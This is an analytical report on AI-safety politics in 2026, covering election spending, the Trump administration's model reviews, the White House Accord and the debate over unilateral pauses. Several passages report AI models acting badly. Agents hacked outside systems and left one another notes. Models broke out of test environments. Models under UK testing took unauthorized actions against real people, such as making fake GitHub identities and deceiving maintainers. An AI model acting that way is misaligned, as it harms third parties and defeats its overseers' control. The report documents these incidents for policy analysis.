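Even so, the results could help the safety advocates. Leading the Future's losses weakened its threat to spend money, whether or not voters cared about its advertisements, and Hashim expected members of Congress to fear the group less. He predicted that a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, would pass early in 2027, though Trump would still have to sign it. Lori Trahan (2026), the Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters had backed AI guardrails and that her party could not wait until 2028 to deliver them.

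The advocates lost standing with Republicans. Public First had spent money on Republican candidates so that AI safety would have supporters in both parties, but most of those candidates will not be in Congress.

### Taking Anthropic's money

Anthropic's gifts let the advocates' opponents explain the whole campaign as a company paying to spread fear so that it would get rules that suited it. David Sacks had made this accusation in 2025, and according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, he made it again in September 2026, when he suggested that a researcher's alarmed resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated". Just after Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, called the sale the culmination of a long campaign to frighten people and rig the industry's rules in Anthropic's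 favor.

The best reply is that the rules would bind Anthropic too, since the RAISE Act and California's SB 53 place duties on developers of the most advanced models. These laws put no burden on a start-up that trains small models, so they are a poor way to keep new competitors out. But Anthropic could still gain from them, because it already employs many safety researchers and a testing requirement might cost it less than it would cost a rival with fewer.

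Public First raised most of its first $80 million from donors other than Anthropic, and employees of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all gave to its super PAC. After the July gift, though, Anthropic had supplied $40 million, or up to two-fifths of the group's known fundraising. An organization that depends this heavily on one donor knows what would upset that donor without being told. The real test of Public First's independence would be a bill that it wanted and Anthropic opposed.

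Advocates could not easily answer this charge by pointing to the other donors, because most of them were anonymous. A super PAC must name its donors, but a 501(c)(4) need not, so when Public First Action gives to one of its super PACs, the public record shows only the nonprofit's name. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* concludes that unnamed people must have given the $5.5 million or more that the nonprofit had passed to the super PACs, since Anthropic had barred its own gift from federal elections. In the second quarter of 2026, the nonprofit sent another sum of nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy alone.

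Transformer found this embarrassing for a group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. Leading the Future named all its donors, but it also funded Build American AI, a nonprofit that does not name its own. Public First Action would not discuss its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at Berkeley who had openly given $500,000, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard" and that he had wanted to counteract the industry's political spending.

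The arrangement is common and legal, as Cohen says, but that does not answer the objection. Advocates ask AI companies to publish their safety plans because outsiders cannot otherwise check whether the companies are telling the truth. Manhattan voters who saw an advertisement for Bores likewise could not find out who had paid for it. Some donors may have had good reasons to stay anonymous, since OpenAI had subpoenaed several of its critics the year before and Sacks was attacking the field's funders by name. Those reasons would justify hiding a gift to a charity more easily than a gift meant to help elect a member of Congress.

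Some critics objected less to who gave the money than to how it was spent. One reader complained to Transformer that Public First was funding Trump-aligned conservatives with no real commitment to AI safety, and antagonizing possible allies on the left by spending in contested Democratic primaries. The November results make the complaint about funding conservatives look stronger, though the group could not have known in the spring how badly Republicans would do.

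In October, Anthropic tried to separate some of its wealth from politics by promising shares to a new charitable fund. None of those shares will pay for lobbying or political giving, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The promise covers only the fund, so the company can still give its own money to Public First Action, as it did in February and July. Guardrails Alliance offers advocates another source of support, but it is also committed to workers' rights and says it aims to make AI money "politically toxic". Lasher's speech suggests that a politician who shares that aim may not make an exception for Anthropic.

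## The administration returns to testing and voluntary commitments, April to December 2026

While both sides were raising money for the midterm elections, the Trump administration took up an idea it had mocked in 2025, that the government should examine powerful AI models before companies release them. The change began in April 2026 with Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding ways to break into computer systems that officials considered it a national security risk.

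### Mythos and the first testing agreements

Anthropic had let only about 50 companies use a preview of Mythos. When it planned to raise the number to 120, the White House objected on security grounds, Platformer reported in May. The US National Security Agency was already using the model to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products.

The administration was fighting Anthropic in court at the time. The company had refused to allow the Pentagon "all lawful use" of its models, and officials had tried to designate it a "supply chain risk". Some officials were therefore phasing out Anthropic's models over six months while others were trying to get more agencies access to Mythos.

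In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI said they would give the government early access to their models for CAISI to review. Platformer, whose author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, wrote that this closely resembled the system under Biden. The new arrangement was weaker in one way, because Biden's order had required companies to report their test results, while these companies had only agreed to cooperate.

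### The order that stalled in May

The White House was also discussing an executive order that might create a formal review of new models. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said officials were studying a process "just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market until its maker shows that it is safe and effective, so he seemed to be describing a licensing system. Other officials, including Susie Wiles and David Sacks, quickly played this down, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*. Hassett then said that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs".

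White House officials did not divide neatly into camps. Wiles had become more open to warnings about AI after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the danger to banks, but she still rejected Hassett's comparison. Sacks, who by then co-chaired the president's science council, accepted that AI-assisted hacking was a serious threat. But he thought the real problem was that Chinese and other models would have the same abilities within about six months, so he wanted the government to strengthen the country's computer systems and leave American companies alone.

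Officials also disagreed about whether the Commerce Department or the national security agencies should do the testing. CAISI, part of Commerce, published a page about its new agreements with the companies. Days later its staff were told to take the page down and given no reason. The White House and Commerce would not say on the record whether the program was continuing. Trump's trip to Beijing that month caused further delay.

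Trump signed an order on June 2. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) describes its aims as promoting innovation, reducing burdensome regulation and working with companies to protect computer systems from attack. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) explains that the order also told officials to create a process for reviewing advanced models. The director of the NSA would decide which models it covered, using tests the government could keep secret. The national security agencies had won much of the argument. Advocates who had defended CAISI would get government testing, but the public might learn little about the results.

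### Holding back new models

In June, before the review system was in place, the administration forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and asked OpenAI to delay the general release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed to release it in stages. Mythos 5 returned on a limited basis after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. A year earlier, Lutnick had promised that safety standards would no longer limit innovators.

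The directive to Anthropic went further than anything in Biden's order, which had given officials no power to stop a release. Sacks objected publicly, writing that Trump had been right to favor innovation and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril". Two security evaluations partly supported him, finding that Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. Holding back an American model does little to stop attackers who can use a Chinese one. A delay could still be useful if companies used it to fix the flaws the new model had found.

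Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, said this was "how you crash the U.S. AI market". Several investors and executives told Axios that they could accept regulation but wanted clear rules instead of decisions made one model at a time.

On August 4 officials presented the new review system to the leading companies at the White House. The companies accepted it, but the administration said it would not publish it. Nolan pieced together the main terms from people familiar with the briefing and other press reports:

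- The system covers closed models (ones that outsiders cannot download) that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk. Neither term has a clear definition.
- A developer can choose to hand over a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the company's own staff can make only limited use of it.

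Limiting staff access was sensible, because a company can use a dangerous model internally long before selling it. But 30 days is a short time. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had been testing an unreleased model, and OpenAI's researchers traced the trouble to early May, when agents struggling with their tasks began leaving one another notes. A review just before launch would have started too late to catch this. The system also appears to leave out models that anyone can download, including the Chinese ones that worried Washington most.

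Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had welcomed CAISI in 2025, criticized the secrecy, writing, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer, who had first proposed the moratorium on state AI laws, also disliked the secrecy, but his concern was overregulation. He called the system a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's. Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency to do the work in public.

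### Calls to slow down, and Trump's answer

By September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all admitted that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. Anthropic reported four cases. In July, models that the British AI Security Institute was testing also took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, such as inventing identities on the programming site GitHub and deceiving people who maintain software there. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards, but its researchers did not fully understand why the models had turned to real targets.

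Dario Amodei became the industry's most prominent advocate of slower development. His company was preparing to go public, and its leaked prospectus described a path to a value of more than $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

On September 28, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The next day, Sam Altman told CNBC that the company was "pacing" its progress, which sometimes meant not training a model, and that it needed to be able to make confident claims about safety. He also said OpenAI would put off its own sale of shares until it could make safety decisions with confidence. But OpenAI announced a large set of new products the same day, and it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. The New York Times reported that OpenAI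 executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals, and it does not make their models safer, so a coordinated slowdown would be worth much more than one company's restraint. In March, protesters in San Francisco asked each chief executive to promise to pause if all the others did. By September, Amodei was publicly urging slower development, though there is no evidence that the protest changed his mind.

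Trump would not help arrange a slowdown. On September 29 he promised never to "stifle" a technology that he expected to surpass the industrial revolution, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He described AI as a contest with China in which there was no second place. The two countries had agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump saw little reason to cooperate further. "We're leading," he said. "Why would I want to do anything?"

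### The White House Accord

Later that day Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (by then part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its title, the accord deals with advanced AI generally.

The idea came from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced it to a conversation at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before, where Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent a draft around before the lunch at which the executives agreed to it. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reported that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon came to the lunch but did not sign. Safety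 groups had no known part in the drafting.

The Accord is less than 400 words and calls on companies to set up four layers of controls. It gave no dates, but on December 3 the White House published deadlines that the six companies and its AI task force had agreed on. The table combines the description of the Accord in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) with the deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

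| Layer | What the company should do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Technical controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) in training and use, and stop them from hacking systems in unintended ways | Publish a roadmap by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
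| External auditor | Independently assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, with no date for finishing the audit |
| Board committee | Oversee the work, receive the auditors' reports and make sure the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, so a national security official leads this effort too.

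Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor and has until a month later to adopt the minimum standards for its controls, so an auditor could find that a company has followed its own rules even when those rules are too weak. Unlike the Center for AI Policy's bill, the Accord provides no government office to check the audits or block a release. It has no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding".

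The Accord still changed what the administration would put in writing. Lutnick's examples of risk in 2025 had all been of people misusing AI, but the Accord asks companies to watch for models that act against their makers' intentions. It also says that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws".

### A start, or a substitute for rules

Amodei called the Accord "a start". Sacks treated it as an achievement in itself, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety under Trump's leadership. The disagreement matters because a pledge can prepare the way for a law or give politicians a reason not to pass one. Elon Musk, who had also signed, said the executives had basically agreed to "grading each other's homework", according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

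The safety groups' response was quieter than one might expect. In the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described the Accord neutrally as a set of voluntary commitments. The same issue covered the launch of Team Human, a public movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI down, which the Accord does not mention. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation had said that rules protecting the public could not be a "handshake deal with tech companies". By that standard the Accord was still a handshake deal, though it improved on the secret review system because anyone could read it.

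Some of the harshest criticism came from outside the safety movement. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the companies' race would reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the public should put so much faith in self-policing after the summer's hacking incidents. Jia's colleague Shri Narayanan, however, thought the Accord balanced regulation with the freedom companies need, including to find better safety methods.

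Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already doing some of the things they promised, or had promised them before. The Accord could still help, since Meta or xAI may now find it harder to skip a step that Anthropic takes. Éric Barbry, a French lawyer quoted by New Vision, said companies could not simply ignore such a code while demands for regulation were growing. But he pointed out that an audit does not prevent an incident and that nobody is responsible for punishing a company that breaks its commitments.

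### Why the administration changed course

Both sides of the advocates' dispute had reason to claim credit for the shift. Insiders could say that years of briefings had prepared officials for Mythos, while campaigners could point to the White House's fear of voters. The order of events and the content of each measure help distinguish between these explanations.

There is little evidence that advisers concerned about safety caused the change. The administration's position moved little before April 2026, and the role of the people those advisers had placed in government grew little. According to Platformer, officials were still pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop AI safety bills in the weeks before the change. The administration pushed Collin Burns out of CAISI after four days in the same month that Mythos alarmed it, and then gave the key decisions to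 the NSA. Treasury Secretary Bessent's warning did matter, but he was worried about banks, and no known evidence connects his warning to a safety fellow or think tank.

The insiders have a better claim to have made a quick response possible. When officials wanted someone to test models in May, CAISI already existed and had dealt with the companies before. Advocates had argued for keeping it when few in the administration seemed interested. Their arguments plausibly helped, though Republicans worried about China had also defended the center.

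Public pressure does not explain the administration's actions in the spring and summer well. A government trying to calm voters would want them to know what it was doing, but the administration took down CAISI's page and kept its review system secret. Public pressure explains September much better. Rugaber and colleagues described the White House meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI. The executives also agreed to give more money to schools near data centers or to lower energy costs, and Trump predicted that data centers would become "very popular". Those promises addressed the complaints of local opponents of data centers, whom safety advocates had mostly not organized, and do not show that anyone at the White House was responding to a march about superintelligence.

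The election was five weeks away when Trump signed the Accord, which probably affected the timing and the ceremony. But the administration set deadlines a month after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, which suggests the election was not its only reason. Three days after the vote, Rowe (2026) reported in *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* that the administration had canceled a panel with the two technology executives. The cancellation suggests it did not want voters to see it with such executives. The defeat may also have given it a new reason to make the Accord look serious, since the next Congress was likely to write stricter rules. A company that has hired an auditor by January can argue that it does not need a law requiring one. The dates fit this explanation, but there is no direct evidence that the White House was thinking this way.

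The models' abilities explain the timing best. Officials began discussing reviews within weeks of seeing what Mythos could do, and held back new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in June. The Accord's clause about unintended hacking followed a summer in which several companies' models had done this. The measures also concentrated on cybersecurity, where the new abilities were most obvious. Officials are unlikely to have acted just because Anthropic, which made Mythos, said it was dangerous. The administration distrusted the company and had dismissed its earlier warnings as a plot to capture regulators, but the NSA could try the model for itself.

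The administration's older commitments seem to explain why its response was voluntary. Trump still wanted to win the AI race, Sacks still opposed restrictions, and the head of a company that would have to follow the Accord wrote the first draft. The models' abilities do not explain the choice, because other governments watched the same incidents and responded differently. On September 21, more than 20 of them, including Germany and Canada, asked for compulsory tests and outside reviews of the leading models, New Vision reported. The United States did not sign their declaration, and neither did Britain, France, China or Russia. The older commitments also seem to explain why the August system left out downloadable models, since fear of hacking cannot explain it if Chinese ones were already as capable.

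## Autumn 2026: should safety-minded people and companies stop on their own?

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, three weeks before the chief executives signed the White House Accord. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

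Advocates had long argued over whether to advise governments they thought reckless. Coxon's resignation raised a harder version of that question, because as a pretraining researcher he had helped build the AI systems he feared.

### Coxon's reasons and the reaction

Coxon mainly feared recursive self-improvement, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he considered the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, though he did not call it fake. He was leaving the industry altogether and called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

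He also accused his former colleagues of not being candid. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers chose their words "to sound sensible" in the press but told him privately that they were afraid. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes the post at length. Rob Bensinger had made a similar charge from outside the companies in April. This time Evan Hubinger, who led Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote. He put the chance of that within ten years at more than 10%, and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

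Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, and complained that such warnings leave people "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". The writer Cal Newport responded more angrily in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Others thought Hubinger had blundered, or was advertising Anthropic's power weeks before it sold shares to the public. David Sacks suggested that someone had orchestrated Coxon's resignation. Coxon's finances count against that theory, since he told Mitchell that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, when the company was heading for a valuation of perhaps $2 trillion.

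Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the warning was old. It probably spread partly because models at both companies had broken out of their testing environments that summer. Hubinger's agreement must have helped too. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* compares that agreement to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

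The day after Coxon resigned, Paul Christiano, who had once led OpenAI's alignment work, joined the company's board and its safety committee. His fears were similar to Coxon's. He wrote that if anyone built superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expected humanity to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die".

### Plan A and Plan C

Scott Alexander defended the people who stay. His *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), published on October 31, sorted a set of strategies from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, into two categories.

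Plan A is to work for a global pause in AI development, ideally lasting decades, to give researchers time to learn how to align AI with what people intend. The plan needs an alarmed public, well-informed politicians, and technology to detect cheating on the pause.

Plan C applies if nobody manages to arrange that pause. The companies that take alignment seriously stay ahead of the ones that don't. When their systems are on the brink of superintelligence, they stop together for as long as their joint lead lasts and spend that time on alignment research. Just before their rivals catch up, they release a superintelligence that they hope is safe. Alexander calls this "burning the lead". The companies wait until the last moment to stop so that they can study, and get help from, systems very close to the ones they are worried about. Alexander admits that the plan is dangerous, but can't think of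 a better one for that situation.

Until about 2023, he writes, most people in AI safety thought a pause was unlikely and prepared for Plan C. After ChatGPT got the public's attention, they put more effort into Plan A, which he thinks was sensible. But by 2026 he thought they had gone too far, and that newcomers saw Plan C as an excuse to build AI faster.

His case depends a good deal on how likely a pause is. An October 2026 report by a group led by a Berkeley statistician and a Berkeley philosopher concludes that a pause of at least ten years is feasible, assuming world leaders want to pause if they can trust the others to do the same. *Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?* (Weinberg 2026) describes a plan in which factories would stop making chips that can train powerful new models and instead make chips that can run only approved ones. The new chips would eventually replace most of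 the old stock. Two weeks before the report, however, President Trump had said that he saw little reason to cooperate.

### The case against stopping alone

SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", Alexander's name for a position he thought was becoming dominant among his friends. He describes it as three demands:

- A company that takes alignment seriously must stop, even if its rivals will carry on.
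- Its employees should quit, including those who do safety research and those who think their employer is better than its competitors.
- A country that takes alignment seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expects China to keep racing.

Alexander supports a pause, but he objects that these demands would ruin Plan C while raising the chance of Plan A only slightly, if at all. If only the worried companies stop, he argues, the race will continue and someone less worried will win it.

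Decker (2026) adds an economic argument in *Three Points About AI Safety*. He argues that close monitoring and delays cost money, and that a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up, and all of them would take bigger risks to get ahead. Decker is less worried than Alexander's critics, since he sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years. An AI company sponsored his post, though he says this did not affect his views.

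An example with invented numbers shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a cautious company is six months ahead of a rival that will stop only under a global pause. Humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90% with a pause. Without one, it is 50% if the cautious company uses its lead for safety research, and 20% if the rival reaches powerful AI first. If the cautious company keeps going, the chance of a pause is 10%, so humanity's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is 54% (10% of 90% plus 90% of 50%).

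If the company stops for good, it gives up the 50% and must hope its example leads to a pause. The last column covers a less trustworthy company, which has only a one-in-four chance of burning its lead and otherwise does no better than the rival. If that company keeps going, its chance of a good outcome is 34%.

| Chance of a pause if the company stops (illustrative) | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Gain or loss from stopping, trustworthy company | Gain or loss from stopping, less trustworthy company |
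|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | −27 points | −7 points |
| 30% | 41% | −13 points | +7 points |
| 50% | 55% | +1 point | +21 points |
| 70% | 69% | +15 points | +35 points |

The trustworthy company should stop only if that would raise the chance of a pause from 10% to almost 50%, which is a lot to expect from one company's example. The less trustworthy company needs to raise it only to about 20%. If six months is far too short to solve alignment, as Yudkowsky and Soares would say, the 50% falls toward 20%, and almost any increase in the chance of a pause justifies stopping.

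The numbers are much smaller for one employee. Suppose losing a pretraining researcher shortens the trustworthy company's lead by one day. On the same assumptions, her resignation does more good than harm if it raises the chance of a pause by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Most resignations won't do that, because nobody outside the company hears about them, but Coxon's might have. The case for resigning is weaker for a leading alignment researcher, because Plan C relies on people like her to use the lead well.

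### Is it wrong to build it at all?

Many of Alexander's critics did not think a calculation like this could settle the matter. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, "If you are helping build something that might kill everyone, maybe stop doing that." He thought anyone who carried on needed an extremely good reason. He agreed with Alexander that Plan A probably won't happen and that the world needs a backup, but he disagreed that people who call for stopping are wrecking it.

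The most personal reply came from Vitalik Buterin (2026), the Ethereum co-founder whose gift had made the Future of Life Institute so independent. *Contra Scott on SURA* called Alexander one of Buterin's five greatest heroes and used Alexander's own earlier essays against him. Those essays taught that people should fight with methods that would make the world better if everyone used them. Buterin argued that Plan C fails this test because if every company that considers itself the careful one speeds up to stay ahead, they all race and none has much of a lead to use up. He saw Plan C as a more thoughtful-sounding version of the openly nationalist demand that America build powerful AI first, and the same in practice.

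This argument is strong because what it describes has already happened once. OpenAI's founders started it partly because they feared what Google would do with advanced AI, and OpenAI then became one of the companies that others felt they had to beat.

Alexander replied that he also wanted a bargain, preferably among governments and otherwise among the careful companies. But if attempts at a bargain failed, he saw no reason for the better side to surrender. He would not ask Ukrainian soldiers to desert because war is evil, or ask one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

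Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, offered different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens' militia or arrest it too. In another, an employee works at a safety company that has decided to build a doomsday device, reasoning that its staff are more upstanding than the competition.

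Ukraine's weapons protect Ukraine, but a doomsday device is dangerous whoever owns it. Which comparison fits depends on how much safer six months of research would make the careful company's superintelligence. Alexander's comparisons are fair if the research would make a large difference, and Pace's are better if it would make almost none. The moral argument therefore rests partly on the same guess as the table.

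But part of the case for quitting does not depend on whether quitting improves the outcome. A researcher who agrees with Hubinger is, by her own estimate, helping to impose a risk of more than 10% on billions of people who never accepted it. She may think she has no right to do that, even if her replacement would be more careless. Doctors who refuse to take part in executions reason in much the same way, though the execution may go ahead without them and go worse. Alexander's argument gives her no reason to stay, but it does give her a reason not to condemn a colleague who stays to make the outcome less bad.

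### What leaving tells the public

Mowshowitz thought it obvious that people help when they quit a leading company and raise the alarm. His best evidence is Coxon's resignation, which drew many times more views without paid promotion than the most popular video ControlAI had paid for. The two totals are not really comparable, because X counts a view whenever a post appears on a screen, but the gap is enormous. The effect of that attention is less clear. Bernie Sanders convened senators for a briefing on AI's dangers the next week, but he had already proposed banning superintelligence.

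Coxon's warning also owed much of its force to support from the head of alignment science, who had not left and was harder for critics to call eccentric than a departing engineer. If every worried employee resigned as Coxon did, nobody inside would be left to support the next person's warning.

A whole company that stopped would send a much stronger signal. But Anthropic had most influence on the White House in 2026 because it had built Mythos, which officials could try. A company that had stopped in 2025 would have had nothing comparable to show them, although a competitor would presumably have built something similar before long.

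The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) argued in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander had attacked the least sensible version of a unilateral pause. In the version Irving prefers, a company announces that it has stopped training more capable models, moves the staff concerned to alignment and product work, and invites others to join. If they don't, it starts training again.

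This would sacrifice far less than stopping for good. If the trustworthy company in the example tried it for one month and lost a sixth of its lead, it would need to raise the chance of a pause from 10% to only 20%, instead of to almost 50%. The staff would also spend some of the month on alignment, so not all of it would be lost.

Deciding when to start again is difficult, because a rival might claim to have paused and quietly carry on, or might pause only some of its work. Irving uses this point against Alexander, since a promise to pause if others do requires the same judgment, and companies rarely act on such ambiguous evidence. Irving's own plan has this problem too, but his argument is still the stronger one because a company can define its own pause without negotiating the terms with anyone. By early December, Dario Amodei was describing steps that Anthropic had already taken alone,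 according to *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) defended stopping more generally. She argued that stopping AI too little would be far worse than stopping it too much, because a society that stopped could easily start again. She compared the fear of stopping too much to that of a man on fire who won't let anyone put him out in case he can never get warm again. This is a good argument for Plan A but a weaker one for a single company, which cannot stop AI by stopping its own work.

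### Would a company burn its lead?

Plan C requires a company to stop just when it has the most valuable product in the world. Its investors would want it to sell the product, its rivals would be getting closer every week, and its own researchers might well disagree about whether another month's pause was necessary.

Long before Alexander's essay, some advocates doubted that America would spend its full lead in the race on safety. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, an October 2025 post on nearly the same choice, treated that outcome as "the optimistic alternative case" rather than the default. Its author thought that many people who sincerely wanted to make a race safer worked beside others who mainly wanted status and had persuaded themselves that their own company had to win for safety's sake. The two groups are hard to tell apart, perhaps even for the people in them. One commenter listed other possible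 motives for preferring the race, including money, a wish to feel in control, and a fear of looking weird in front of friends.

Bad motives make it less likely that anyone will carry out Plan C's last step, though they don't make the plan wrong. In spring 2026 Anthropic kept Mythos from general release, and in September OpenAI halted the rollout of a model. Both companies gave up some revenue, but neither stopped for anything like six months. Anthropic has since gained public shareholders.

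The practical disagreement is narrower than the language of the dispute suggests. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* argued that efforts to survive the race already had much more money than efforts to stop it, so an extra person or dollar might do more good working toward a pause, even for someone who thought a pause unlikely. Mowshowitz regarded the two efforts as mostly complementary. Herd and cousin_it (2026), in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, began on opposite sides, exchanged drafts in private, and convinced each other on many points.

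### OpenAI's dismissals

People who stay usually say they can do some good by objecting from inside. On October 9, a month after Coxon left Anthropic, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

OpenAI said it fired the three researchers for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that the company objected to how Korbak had communicated with the outside testing organization METR, and that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's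 messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be largely true. An outside tester needs information about unreleased models that competitors would also want, so a researcher could do his job and break a rule in the same message. Judging whether OpenAI treated the three fairly would require knowing what they shared, what the rules said, and whether the company had let other employees do the same.

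The effect on their colleagues does not depend much on who was right. A researcher who is unsure what she may tell METR now has good reason to tell it less, and the conditions the attorneys general set for OpenAI in 2025 don't protect employees who raise concerns.

Hubinger had publicly given his opinion that his employer might help kill everyone and had no plan to prevent it, while Korbak's dispute was over information. Employees at these companies seem freer to say what they fear than to tell outsiders what a particular model did in a test. But outsiders need those test results to know whether a company has paused or is really giving up its lead to work on safety. The auditors that OpenAI and the other companies had promised to hire by December 31 will need them too.
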